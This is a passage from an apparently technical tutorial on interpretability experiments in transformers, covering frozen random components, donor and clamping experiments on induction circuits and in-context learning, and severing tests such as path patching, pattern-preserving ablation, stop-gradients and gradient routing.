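| Embeddings only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When only the output layer is trained, the frozen layers respond to each input exactly as they did before training, and the model mostly fails at retrieval. A model with the same kind of frozen layers retrieves perfectly when only its embeddings are trained. The learned embeddings must account for the difference, because the layers between the embeddings and the output never change in either case.

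Dong and colleagues also proved that one layer of attention with frozen random queries and keys (Frozen-QK), followed by an MLP, can approximate any continuous function of a sequence as closely as desired. This holds provided the inputs stay within a bounded range and each output depends only on its own position and earlier ones. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, and it gives no upper limit on the number of heads required.

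### Why a fixed attention pattern fails

MixiT freezes the attention pattern, but it also differs from the standard model in other ways. Its pattern is the same for every input, and its mixing weights can be negative, which softmax weights never are. The standard model encodes position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. MixiT has no queries or keys, so it adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding at the start. Any of these differences could contribute to its failure on retrieval.

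Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed attention pattern. They point out that the output of MixiT's attention is a linear function of its input, while an induction head's is not. But the whole model also has MLPs, which are nonlinear, and it perfectly solves modular addition, a nonlinear function of two tokens. So the linearity of its attention does not prove that MixiT can't learn retrieval.

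Better evidence comes from models in which the attention pattern is the same for every input but can still change during training. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained several versions of a language model, each with the same number of weights (about 500 million). In two versions, the queries and keys came from a fixed sequence instead of the input, while the values came from the input as usual. In another, the queries and keys came from the input tokens' raw embeddings, before any layer had added context. One of the benchmarks, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which usually requires the wider context.

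| Source of the queries and keys | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current activations (standard) | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Fixed random vectors | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| One fixed text | 79.1 | 1.4% |
| Raw embeddings of the input tokens | 79.9 | 3.3% |
| None (an MLP in place of attention) | 993.5 | 0.0% |

Models that used the same attention pattern for every input scored poorly even when their query and key weights were learned. These models also kept softmax, so negative mixing weights can't explain their poor scores. MixiT's attention pattern doesn't depend on the input either, and this is probably a large part of its weakness in language modelling as well.

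In the version with raw embeddings, the attention pattern changes with the input, but perplexity is about as poor as with a fixed text. An induction head needs a key that contains information about the preceding token, which a raw embedding lacks. Frozen-QK avoids this problem because its frozen weights act on activations that already include context.

A model doesn't need such patterns in every layer. When Xue and colleagues used standard attention in every second layer, perplexity recovered to 39.3 with the random vectors and 38.5 with the fixed text.

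For retrieval, Zhong and Andreas tested another fixed pattern, in which attention adds up all the tokens so far. Accuracy was 17.67%, so an unlucky random matrix probably does not explain MixiT's score.

### The limits of random layers

In Zhong and Andreas's experiment, the frozen layers worked only when they were wide. The random transformer solved all four tasks when its activations had 1,024 numbers. When they had 16, it got only 1.3% of new modular additions right, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained model of the same width. A frozen-component control run only on the narrow model would have suggested that the layers need to be trained.

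Zhong and Andreas suggest that the learned embeddings steer the activations into a small subspace in which the random layers already perform the right computation. A wider network contains more of these subspaces. As evidence, they trained random transformers to imitate other small transformers. The error rose sharply as the imitated model's width increased from 12 to 32.

Random layers are also poor at storing information. On a memorisation task, the random transformer learned 4.53% of the associations, compared with 80.54% for a fully trained one. On simple children's stories, its loss was 2.64, compared with 1.35 for the fully trained model. A fully trained model of width 32 did about as well on the stories as the random transformer, with 0.7 million trained weights instead of about 10 million.

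Adding layers can also make a random transformer less accurate. When Dong and colleagues repeated the decimal addition task, its accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 23.53% with eight. They found that the activations of different tokens become more alike as they pass through more random layers, which leaves later layers with less information for distinguishing the tokens. MixiT stayed at 100% with 16 layers, which they attribute to the careful scaling of its random matrix. However, MixiT's MLPs are also trained, so scaling may not be the only reason.

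A frozen random component can also serve as the control for a frozen trained one, to test whether the trained values matter rather than whether the component has to learn. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) froze six layers from Gemma 4 31B, a language model pretrained on text. Small trainable modules at either end adapted the layers to tasks on strings of bits. The control was a frozen random transformer with the same width and number of layers. In the table, 0.5 is the error rate of random guessing.

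| Task | Error, frozen pretrained layers | Error, frozen random layers (two seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.181 | 0.283 and 0.308 |
| Binary addition | 0.209 | 0.380 and 0.379 |
| Rule 90 (each new bit depends on its two neighbours) | 0.252 | 0.474 and 0.493 |

The pretrained values clearly helped on these tasks. The difference was larger on a simulated robot task, where agents built on a frozen pretrained layer succeeded 60.22% of the time, compared with about 1% for those built on a random layer. But 60.22% is the mean of three runs, two of which peaked at 96% and 88% while the third stayed at 0%.

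Frozen pretrained layers may not be the best choice even if they outperform frozen random layers. A small transformer trained from scratch had an error of only 0.068 on copying.

### Checklist for a frozen-component control

1. Check the starting scale. Most transformers divide attention scores by √d, where d is the length of a query, but Gemma 4 does not. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent with a variance of 1, and d is 256, undivided scores typically differ by 16 or more. A gap of 16 gives one position almost nine million times the weight of another. Random Gemma layers therefore attend to almost a single position each. For this reason, Bektursun rejected them as a test of the architecture alone and used a random transformer with standard scaling.

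2. Tune the learning rate separately for each arm. A study by Lu and colleagues in 2021 reported that mostly frozen pretrained transformers matched or beat fully trained ones on tasks such as classifying images. It used a learning rate of 0.001 for almost every task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and found that lower rates reversed the ranking. At the best rate for each version, accuracy on a standard set of small images was 61.8% with frozen random layers, 66.3% with frozen pretrained layers and 77.8% with everything trained from scratch. Dong and colleagues tuned each variant for most tasks, but used one learning rate for the memorisation scores in the table.

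3. Count the trainable weights. Freezing the MLPs in Dong and colleagues' memorisation test removed half of the trainable weights, while freezing the queries and keys removed only 8%. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, faced the same problem in an experiment that froze attention weights at already trained values. Unfreezing them raised retrieval scores by about two points, but also raised the trainable share of the model from 83.4% to 100%. An extra run that freezes an equal number of weights elsewhere would help to separate the two effects.

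4. Use several random draws. The frozen values are part of the experiment, so a single draw may be unusually good or bad. Ideally, one seed sets the frozen component and another sets everything else, so that the experimenter can vary each independently.

5. Test whether the component's function stayed fixed. Before training, save a set of inputs and the component's response to each, then compare the responses after training. Tokui and colleagues did this for attention by measuring how concentrated it was and how the ranking of tokens had changed. Attention became more concentrated even when its weight matrices were frozen. If the claim requires a fixed function, the experimenter also has to freeze everything that feeds the component, including the embeddings.

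## Supplying a finished component and holding it fixed during training

Freezing a component at its random starting values tests whether that component needs to be trained. The reverse control supplies a component that already works, holds it fixed and trains the rest of the model from scratch. If the rest of the model then learns much sooner, the slow formation of that component was a bottleneck. If the timing hardly changes, either the bottleneck is elsewhere or the rest of the model can't use the supplied component.

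The experimenter can supply the component by copying weights from a *donor*, a model that has already been trained, or by clamping, which sets activations to the values that a perfect component would produce. In both cases, the comparison run should use the same initial weights and training data, but without the supplied component.

### Why parts that learn together produce a plateau

Singh and colleagues used a toy model to explain the plateau and sudden drop in the running example. Parts that would each learn smoothly can produce this curve when they learn together. Three vectors a, b and c have to multiply to the right result:

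L(a, b, c) = ½ Σ (a\*ᵢ b\*ⱼ c\*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The stars mark the true values, and the sum runs over every combination of i, j and k. In the simplest case, each vector is a single number with a true value of 1. The loss is then ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate (1 − abc)bc. Suppose every number still being learned starts at 0.1.

| Held at its true value | Starting rate of change of a |
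|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.010 |
| c | 0.099 |
| b and c | 0.900 |

With nothing held fixed, a grows slowly at first because its gradient is multiplied by b and c, which are both small. The loss stays on a plateau, then drops suddenly as the three numbers grow and speed up each other's growth. Fixing c shortens the plateau but doesn't remove it. With b and c both fixed at 1, a grows at a rate of 1 − a, so the error shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time and the loss follows an exponential curve with no plateau.

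Singh and colleagues also proved that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Near this point, a step of size ε can lower the loss by an amount proportional to ε² with two vectors but only ε³ with three, so the plateau is harder to leave with more vectors.

This suggests that one could find the parts of a real circuit by clamping one computation after another until the rest learns along a smooth curve. If its learning curve still has a plateau, the rest probably contains at least two parts that depend on each other.

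### Clamping the induction circuit

Singh and colleagues applied this method to the network with only Head 3 active in layer 2, which still learns the task with a sudden drop.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Similar to the unclamped curve |
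| All of layer 1's part | Matching and copying the label | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| The whole match operation | Copying the label | Smooth exponential |
| The copy operation | Layer 1 and matching | Small plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1's part and the copy operation | Matching queries to keys | Close to exponential |

The first clamp made one layer-1 head always attend to the previous token. Clamping several heads this way gave similar results, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. The paper's explanation is that some layer-1 heads normally help with copying, and clamping all eight stops them. A separate ablation of the trained network supports this. With layer 2's attention patterns preserved, removing the three previous-token heads left accuracy at 99.85%, while removing the other five lowered it to 34.27%.

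Clamping layer 1's whole contribution took two forward passes. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the first pass gave layer 2 the inputs A A 0 B A. Each label position held the image before it, as if a perfect previous-token head had copied it there, and the query stayed in place. The researchers kept the attention patterns from this pass and reused them in the second, where layer 2 read its values from the original sequence.

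The match clamp fixed Head 3's attention on the correct label. The copy clamp used Head 3's scores for the two labels in the sequence directly as the model's scores for those answers.

From these curves, Singh and colleagues infer that three interacting subcircuits are mainly responsible for the sudden drop:

- **Layer 1** attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- **Query–key matching** reads the query and key from the right places and compares them.
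- **Copying** reads the label and writes it to the output.

Copying counts as one part because the model learned it smoothly once the match operation was in place. The match operation must contain more than one part, since a plateau remained when copying was clamped. The plateau disappeared, or nearly did, when the researchers also clamped layer 1. Earlier work focused on the first two subcircuits and often assumed that copying was easy.

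The count of three depends on judging the shapes of curves, and the last curve was only close to exponential. The layer-1 clamp also made the task slightly easier by supplying information about the previous token separately from the label's own content. Normally, both are added into the same stream and layer 2 has to separate them. The easier task strengthens the evidence that at least two parts remained when only layer 1 was clamped, but it may also have hidden a short plateau in the last run.

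Changing the data gave better evidence that matching and copying are distinct. Increasing the number of image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. In the unclamped network, both changes simply delayed the drop. The division into three subcircuits also held across five starting seeds.

Each finished component speeds up the learning of all the others, so the time savings from clamping different components overlap and can't be treated as each one's share of the delay. Supplying layer 1's part shortened the drop by about 125,000 iterations, and supplying the copy operation shortened it by about 150,000. These savings total about 275,000 iterations, more than the 200,000 the full drop took.

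Adding a finished component to checkpoints from an ordinary run can't replace holding it fixed during training. When Singh and colleagues gave each such checkpoint a perfect match operation and measured the loss, copying seemed to appear suddenly, although the model had learned it smoothly when the component was held fixed during training. In the ordinary run, other unfinished parts had slowed the development of copying, and correcting those parts afterwards can't undo the delay.

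### Clamping activations or fixing weights

If layer 1's weights are copied from a finished network and frozen, how fast the new network learns can depend on which network they came from. Singh and colleagues copied them from three networks that had started from different seeds. All three had learned the task and had several previous-token heads, but the new network learned much faster with weights from the one that shared its starting seed than with weights from either of the others.

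This is probably because networks can store the same information along different directions in the residual stream. Layer 2 has to learn which direction to read from, which is easier if it starts with the same weights as the donor's layer 2 did. The result of a weight transplant therefore depends partly on the choice of donor. Clamping an attention pattern specifies what the head does without imposing a particular encoding, but the experimenter has to know the correct activations for every input, which is rarely possible outside a small artificial task.

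Fixing weights can still identify a bottleneck if the experiment includes parts that fit together. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence and give each sum's remainder after division by 17. In ordinary training, the loss again plateaued and then dropped suddenly. The researchers then fixed the embeddings and the attention layer's query and key weights at their final values, and retrained the rest from random weights. The model learned much faster, with no significant plateau.

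Neither a finished MLP nor finished embeddings supplied together with the output layer had this effect. Gopalani and Hu conclude that learning where to attend is a major bottleneck and that a finished MLP gives little benefit. The second conclusion is less well supported, because an MLP is trained on the output of its own attention layer. A new attention layer may encode the same information in a different form, so the finished MLP may have contained useful computation that did not work with the new layer's output.

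Another of their experiments avoids the problem by using no donor. They multiplied the model's attention to the relevant positions by a constant while it trained. Multiplying by 10 from the start sped up learning, and multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 slowed it.

### Weights from a competing strategy

Supplying a component can also test whether learning one strategy helps a model to learn another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer network that learns to use examples in its input and later stops using them. The task resembles the running example, but it has 12,800 image classes, and each class keeps the same label throughout training. One of the two examples in each sequence always belongs to the query's class, so the model can either copy that example's label or remember the class's label.

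The network eventually settles on a mixture, which the researchers call *context-constrained in-weights learning*, or CIWL. It outputs the label a class had in training, but only if that label appears in the input. Swapping the labels of the two examples shows which strategy the network is using. Suppose class A had the label 24 in training and class B had 25, and the test sequence is A 25 B 24 A. In-context learning gives 25, while CIWL gives 24.

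In ordinary training, in-context learning appeared first and coexisted with CIWL from about 3 million to 20 million sequences, after which CIWL took over. Layer 2 hardly changed during the switch. The main change was in layer 1, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. The two strategies therefore seem to share layer 2, so the slow development of CIWL might help in-context learning form.

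To test this, the researchers trained a new network on data that only in-context learning could solve, with labels that changed from one sequence to the next, and it got stuck on a plateau. They then repeated the run with layer 2 and the output weights copied from a network that had finished ordinary training. They held these parts fixed and trained only the earlier ones. The new network now learned quickly, even though the network that supplied the fixed parts had switched to CIWL by the end of its training.

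### Donors with no experience of in-context learning

The donor in that experiment had used in-context learning earlier in its training, so its weights might have carried traces of it. Singh and colleagues therefore trained new donors on data that only CIWL could solve. Each sequence in this data contained the right label but no example from the query's class. They took layer 2 and the output weights from different checkpoints of this run, froze them in new networks, and trained those networks on the data that only in-context learning could solve.

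| Source of the fixed weights | Does in-context learning form? |
|---|---|
| None (all weights learn) | Stalls on a plateau |
| End of ordinary training | Yes, quickly |
| CIWL-only run, before about 9.8 million sequences | No |
| CIWL-only run, about 9.8 to 31.5 million sequences | Yes |
| CIWL-only run, after about 31.5 million sequences | No |

The successful donors can't contain traces of in-context learning, because their training data never rewarded it. The early checkpoints also serve as a control. Fixing their barely trained layer 2 wasn't enough, so the benefit came from something the successful donors learned during CIWL training.

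The researchers suggest that the late donors failed because layer 2 had become too specialised for CIWL. This explanation fits, but the donor from the end of ordinary training had also switched to CIWL and still worked. Training on ordinary data had probably kept its layer 2 more compatible with in-context learning. If so, the worry about traces was justified, and the first experiment alone would have made CIWL seem helpful for longer than it is.

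The experiment shows that partly formed CIWL can supply what in-context learning needs, but not that it had already done so when in-context learning appeared in ordinary training. In the ordinary run, in-context learning was near its peak from about 3 million sequences, but the earliest useful CIWL-only donor was taken after 9.8 million. The two runs used different data, so the counts are not directly comparable.

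In-context learning does not seem to help CIWL in return. When Singh and colleagues stopped layer-1 heads from attending to the previous token during ordinary training, in-context learning never formed, but CIWL developed much as usual. Fully formed CIWL prevented in-context learning. When they switched networks from CIWL-only data to ordinary data, the networks learned in context for a while if the switch came early, but never did if it came late. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

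They describe it with an extension of the three-vector model:

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖·‖² sums the squares of the results. In-context learning uses a, b and c, while CIWL uses d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c stand for layer 2, so progress on either strategy helps the other. The last term penalises having both a and d, which represent the competing uses of layer 1. If μ is above zero, only CIWL can bring the loss to zero. The vector d has 160 entries and each of the others has 20, so CIWL develops more slowly. In simulations, in-context learning appears and then fades, as it does in the transformer.

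In the model, the first strategy persists when μ is set to zero. The researchers tested this in the transformer by using the same image for the query and its matching example, which made in-context learning as good as CIWL. In-context learning then persisted. This is good evidence for the part of the model that determines which strategy wins, but the prediction doesn't depend much on the shared vectors, so the evidence for sharing comes mainly from the donor experiments.

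Supplying a component can also have the opposite effect and favour a rival strategy. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks on sequences from K different random processes. A network can memorise the K processes and identify which one produced a sequence, or it can use an induction circuit to estimate what usually follows the current state. Induction heads normally formed when K was above about 94. When the researchers gave a later layer the identity of the process during training, memorisation became faster and the threshold rose about tenfold, so induction heads no longer formed over a wide range of K where they otherwise would have.

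### Checking what the donor contributed

Researchers can rule out traces by training a donor on data that never rewards the behaviour, or by building the component by hand. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) hand-built an induction circuit for a language model with 127 million weights. They let the circuit train with the rest of the model, so the experiment tests a head start rather than a fixed component. The donor had trained on 100 million words of English. After the new models had trained on 30 million words, the researchers measured how much of the donor's advantage over a random start each had gained.

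| Parts supplied to a random model | Share of the full donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| Six heads of the induction circuit | 15% |
| First layer and the six circuit heads | 79% |
| First layer and six random heads from the same donor layers | 37% |
| Hand-built induction circuit | 102% |

The researchers used measurements of the donor to design the hand-built circuit but copied none of its weights. The circuit's success makes it very unlikely that hidden knowledge of English in the donor's weights explains the advantage. The comparison with random heads also helps, because any trained weights might have made the model easier to train.

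The second row shows that a useful component can fail without another component it depends on. In the donor, the previous-token heads rely on a constant signal from the first layer's MLP. Setting that MLP's output to zero reduced one head's previous-token score from 0.99 to 0.03, while replacing the output with its average gave a score of 1.00. Someone who transplanted only the six heads might have concluded that the induction circuit hardly mattered.

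A transplant without further training can help to detect such a mismatch. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a test on language models of three sizes whose performance dips temporarily during training. For each size, it copied one head's mature weights into the same head at the bottom of the dip and ran the model without training it. This closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap to the mature model, so the rest of each unfinished model could already use the finished head. The test did not measure whether the head would have made training faster, but if a head passed it and then failed to speed up learning, a mismatch would be a less likely explanation.

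A successful donor or clamp shows only that a component can help, not that ordinary training uses it. In the running example, Singh and colleagues clamped one layer-2 head so that it attended only to the wrong label. The network still learned quickly along a smooth curve, by copying both labels from the input and using the clamped head to subtract the wrong one. This "anti-induction" circuit did not form by itself in the standard task with five labels. To support a claim about ordinary training, the experimenter must also find the component in an ordinary run and show that it forms at the right time.

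Measuring how a freeze changes the timing of learning also requires several seeds. In one run of a two-layer model in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), freezing the input layer for the first 1,000 steps led the model to learn addition at step 11,500 instead of step 19,500, but with another seed the same freeze delayed learning.

### Freezing and lesioning parts of a robot controller

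A smaller design compares two parts of the same trained network, without a separate donor. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk, turn on the spot and hop in a repeating cycle. They grouped neurons that tended to be active together. They called the largest group, which changed least between behaviours, the "self" subnetwork and treated the remaining neurons as the "task" subnetwork.

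While the controller learned its next behaviour, the researchers froze the incoming weights of neurons in one subnetwork or the other, freezing the same number of neurons in each case. In a separate test, they lesioned equal numbers of neurons by giving them new random weights on a similar scale. Each comparison paired runs with the same seed, starting checkpoint and change of behaviour.

| Intervention | Pairs | Better result | Median advantage | Resamples in the same direction |
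|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 594 | Self subnetwork frozen | 1.6% | 92.7% |
| Lesioning | 504 | Task subnetwork lesioned | 0.6% | 91.3% |

The advantages are percentages of the evaluation window, the stretch of training over which the researchers compared the runs. Both results are consistent with the self subnetwork containing something worth keeping, but the effects are small. Support rose above 99% when the researchers ranked results within each type of transition. However, many of the hundreds of pairs came from the same few training runs, so they are not independent experiments.

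Matching the number of neurons is a good control, because freezing more of a network would usually restrict its learning more. But the self subnetwork changed least in ordinary training, so we would expect freezing it to do less harm even if it had no special role in learning new behaviours. The lesion test partly addresses this, since it destroys what the neurons had learned instead of preventing further change. For the freezing test, a third run with nothing frozen would show whether keeping the self subnetwork fixed helps the robot learn or only hinders it less than freezing the same number of other neurons.

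## Severing tests that cut a connection and leave both ends in place

"Severing test" has no settled definition in research on neural networks. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) uses "severing effects experiment" for a test on whole attention layers. It then switches to blocking each module's entire output because the first method did not suppress attention enough. Researchers who cut single connections usually call the method path patching, edge patching, attention knockout or a stop-gradient. Here, "severing test" covers all of these cuts, forward or backward, as long as the components at both ends stay in place.

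A component often sends its output to many others. Li and Janson point out that replacing a component's output is equivalent to replacing it on every outgoing connection at once. Removing a component therefore measures the combined effect of all these connections and can't show which one matters.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements that can be mistaken for each other. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, and B reads A's signal and makes it stronger or weaker.

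Suppose, as an invented example, that A outputs 4 in two networks. In the mediation network, B copies A, and the final score is B's output. In the amplification network, B outputs a quarter of A's value, and the final score is A's output times B's. Removing a component or cutting a connection replaces its signal with 0.

| Intervention | Score, mediation | Score, amplification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
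| Remove A | 0 | 0 |
| Remove B | 0 | 0 |
| Cut A from B | 0 | 0 |
| Cut A from the final score | 4 | 0 |

Only the last intervention distinguishes the two networks.

The residual stream makes this kind of cut easy in a transformer. *Successor Heads* (2023) measures a head's direct effect by running the model normally and replacing the head's output only at the end, after every other component has read the original. It measures the indirect effect by replacing the output from the start, letting later components run on the replacement, and restoring the original at the end.

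### Early forward cuts: attention knockout and path patching

Blocking attention between two positions cuts the direct route from one to the other. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) called this attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They set the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer, which makes the attention weight zero.

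"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The researchers concluded that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

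Attention knockout is an imperfect cut. It covered windows of only 9 layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, so information could still move in layers before or after the window. Attention weights must also sum to one, so blocking one position increases the attention to all the others.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, blocked routes between layers to test whether the model relies on them. He notes that if a cut does no harm, the route may still carry information that other routes can also supply. The model combines the outputs of earlier layers using learned weights, so he could compare each route's weight with the effect of blocking it. In the MLPs, the current state had 60% of the weight and the original embedding had 23%, but blocking the current state lowered the log-probability of the right answer by only 1.25, while blocking the embedding lowered it by 6.38. A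 large weight on a connection therefore doesn't suffice to show that the model depends on it.

Path patching can cut a route through several components. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from pairs of attention heads to any set of routes. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a running sum:

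G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. Giving each occurrence its own copy produces

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The experimenter cuts the route from f₀ into f₁ by changing x₃ to a different input and leaving the other three unchanged. f₀'s direct contribution to the output stays the same because it depends on x₁. Barez and colleagues define the effect of such a cut as the intact model's score minus its score with the connection's signal replaced. ACDC, an automatic method, works backwards from the output and discards every connection whose effect is below a chosen threshold.

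Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test whether the two-step induction circuit explains the induction heads in a two-layer model trained on web text. They kept the circuit's routes and replaced the signals on the induction heads' other routes with signals from different text. On their scale, 100% means the loss on every token is unchanged, and 0% means the result is as inaccurate as cutting off the induction heads completely.

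The circuit scored only 28.2%. The score rose to 48.6% when the researchers also let other first-layer heads pass on information about the token at their own position. The induction heads in this model therefore rely on many connections that the simple circuit leaves out.

### Pattern-preserving ablation

When Olsson and colleagues removed heads but kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they blocked some of the routes by which the removal could affect later layers. This method, pattern-preserving ablation, has three steps:

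1. Run the intact model on an input and save every head's attention pattern.
2. Run the model again on the same input with the chosen head's output set to zero, but make all the other heads use their saved patterns.
3. Compare the results of the two runs.

If attention patterns are held fixed during an ablation, removing a head can't affect later heads through their queries or keys, which determine those patterns. It can still change later heads' values and the final output. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from this method and from full ablation, but the results will differ for previous-token heads, which act mainly through the keys of later heads.

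If the experimenter saves the values as well as the patterns, the removal affects only the direct route to the output. In the running example, Singh and colleagues used this method to cut layer 1's direct route to the output while layer 2 worked as usual. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints, layer 1's direct contribution did help lower the loss, so a connection's importance can change during training.

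Singh and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to examine CIWL, the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning in their network. They tested it on sequences that CIWL can solve but in-context learning can't, where chance accuracy is 50%. They removed the outputs of all the layer-1 heads and chose which parts of layer 2 the removal could affect.

| What the removal of layer 1 can affect | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy left |
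|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact network) | 98.7% | 100% |
| The final output only | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Layer 2's values | 59.3% | 19% |
| Layer 2's keys | 57.5% | 15% |
| Layer 2's queries | 95.4% | 93% |

The 98.5% shows that the layer-1 heads contribute almost nothing directly to the answer. Removing them completely does great damage, so nearly all of their influence must pass through layer 2.

When only the values are affected, layer 2 attends to the same positions as before, but accuracy is 59.3%, so the network needs layer 1 for the content that layer 2 copies from those positions. Accuracy is 57.5% when only the keys are affected, so the network also needs layer 1 to find the right position, even when the content there is intact. When only the queries are affected, accuracy is 95.4%, so layer 2 can form useful queries with little help from layer 1. This makes sense, because the image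 at the query position is already in the residual stream before layer 1.

The cut into the values lowers accuracy by 39.4 points, and the cut into the keys lowers it by 41.2. These drops add up to more than the 48.7 points between the intact network and chance, so they cannot be separate shares of layer 1's contribution. They overlap because copying the answer requires both the right position and usable content, and damage to either is enough to make the network fail.

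The results also don't show that training needed these connections. Singh and colleagues found that a one-layer network can learn CIWL, even though the two-layer network depends heavily on the connections between its layers. This is learned dependence on connections rather than on a component. They suggest that the connections exist because the two-layer network uses its second layer for both CIWL and in-context learning, and their donor experiments support this explanation.

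### Cutting the gradient

A stop-gradient lets a signal pass forward but blocks the gradient on the way back. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, give a simple way to implement it. If a is an activation and m is a number between 0 and 1, the program replaces a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a, but the program treats it as a constant when it calculates gradients. The result equals a for any value of m, but the gradient that passes back is multiplied by m, so setting m to 0 cuts the gradient completely.

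A backward cut has no effect on a finished model, because the model is no longer being trained. During training, it tests whether the training signal from a component has to shape the parts upstream. The component can still learn from the outputs of those parts, which can still learn through their other connections.

An, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this cut in *Wiring Matters*, on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model's backbone processes camera images and an instruction, and its action module chooses the movements. The researchers added an auxiliary head that reads the backbone and predicts where the gripper will next touch something. A trainable connection, called the bridge, passes some of the head's internal signal to the action module.

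| Version | Success, all tasks | Success, goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary head | 93.1% | 90.6% |
| Head with no gradient cut | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Head with gradient cut, bridge starts at zero | 93.6% | 93.4% |
| Head with gradient cut, bridge starts at random values | 96.2% | 96.2% |

Without the cut, adding the head made the robot much worse at tasks where it had to follow an instruction about the goal, but the same kind of head did no harm when the connection was cut. This suggests that the damage came from the head's loss changing the backbone, not from the head's presence or its signal to the action module. Because the version without the cut came from a preliminary configuration and each version had only one seed, the comparison is good evidence of a large effect but not of its exact size.

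When the bridge started at zero, it hardly grew during training. An and colleagues explain that the action module could already get the same information from the backbone, so strengthening the bridge offered little benefit. Another version that started at zero joined the head's signal to the visual signal before a shared layer. Silencing the head's signal after training barely changed this model's success rates, which went from 94.8% to 95.6% on goal tasks and from 82.6% to 83.2% on long tasks.

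They conclude that the head still helped during training, because this version beat the one without a head by 4.2 points on goal tasks. The evidence is weak. This version averaged only 0.7 points higher over all tasks and scored 2.6 points lower on long tasks. The shared layer could also have affected the result, and with only one seed, the difference could be due to chance.

The bridge that started at random values did become important. In a preliminary experiment with such a bridge, silencing the signal lowered success on goal tasks by 28 points, to at most 72%. The model without a head reached 90.6%, so the drop again looks like learned dependence. Before interpreting a cut that has no effect, the experimenter should measure whether the connection ever carried a substantial signal, because cutting a connection that never grew doesn't test whether a working one would have mattered.

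### Controlling which data train which part

In gradient routing, the experimenter cuts gradients for some training examples but not for others. Cloud and colleagues give each connection a separate weight α for each example. The gradient at component v is then

gradient at v = Σ α × (gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v)

The sum runs over every component u that receives v's output, and ∂u/∂v is how fast u changes with v. When every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 stops that example's gradient from passing back through that connection. The forward pass is the same in both cases.

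In an ordinary model, researchers have to find the part that seems responsible for an ability, and they may choose the wrong one. Gradient routing assigns the ability to a part before training, so researchers already know which part to remove when they test that assignment.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They used digits 0 to 4 to train only the first half of the code, and digits 5 to 9 to train only the second half. They also penalised large values in the code. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Codes from a network trained on one group normally work well for the other group too, so the difference between the digits does not fully explain the separation.

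The part can also learn more than researchers assign to it. In a language model, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the word "California" into a single entry of the residual stream. That entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words. They call this absorption. It helps if the aim is to collect a whole topic from a few labelled examples, but removing the part then tests a broader ability than the labels describe.

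*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) builds on gradient routing to train language models with removable modules, one for each restricted topic. When the model trains on a restricted topic, that topic's module and the shared part of the network both contribute to the prediction, while the other topics' modules are switched off. That topic's module always learns from the result, but the shared part learns only some of the time.

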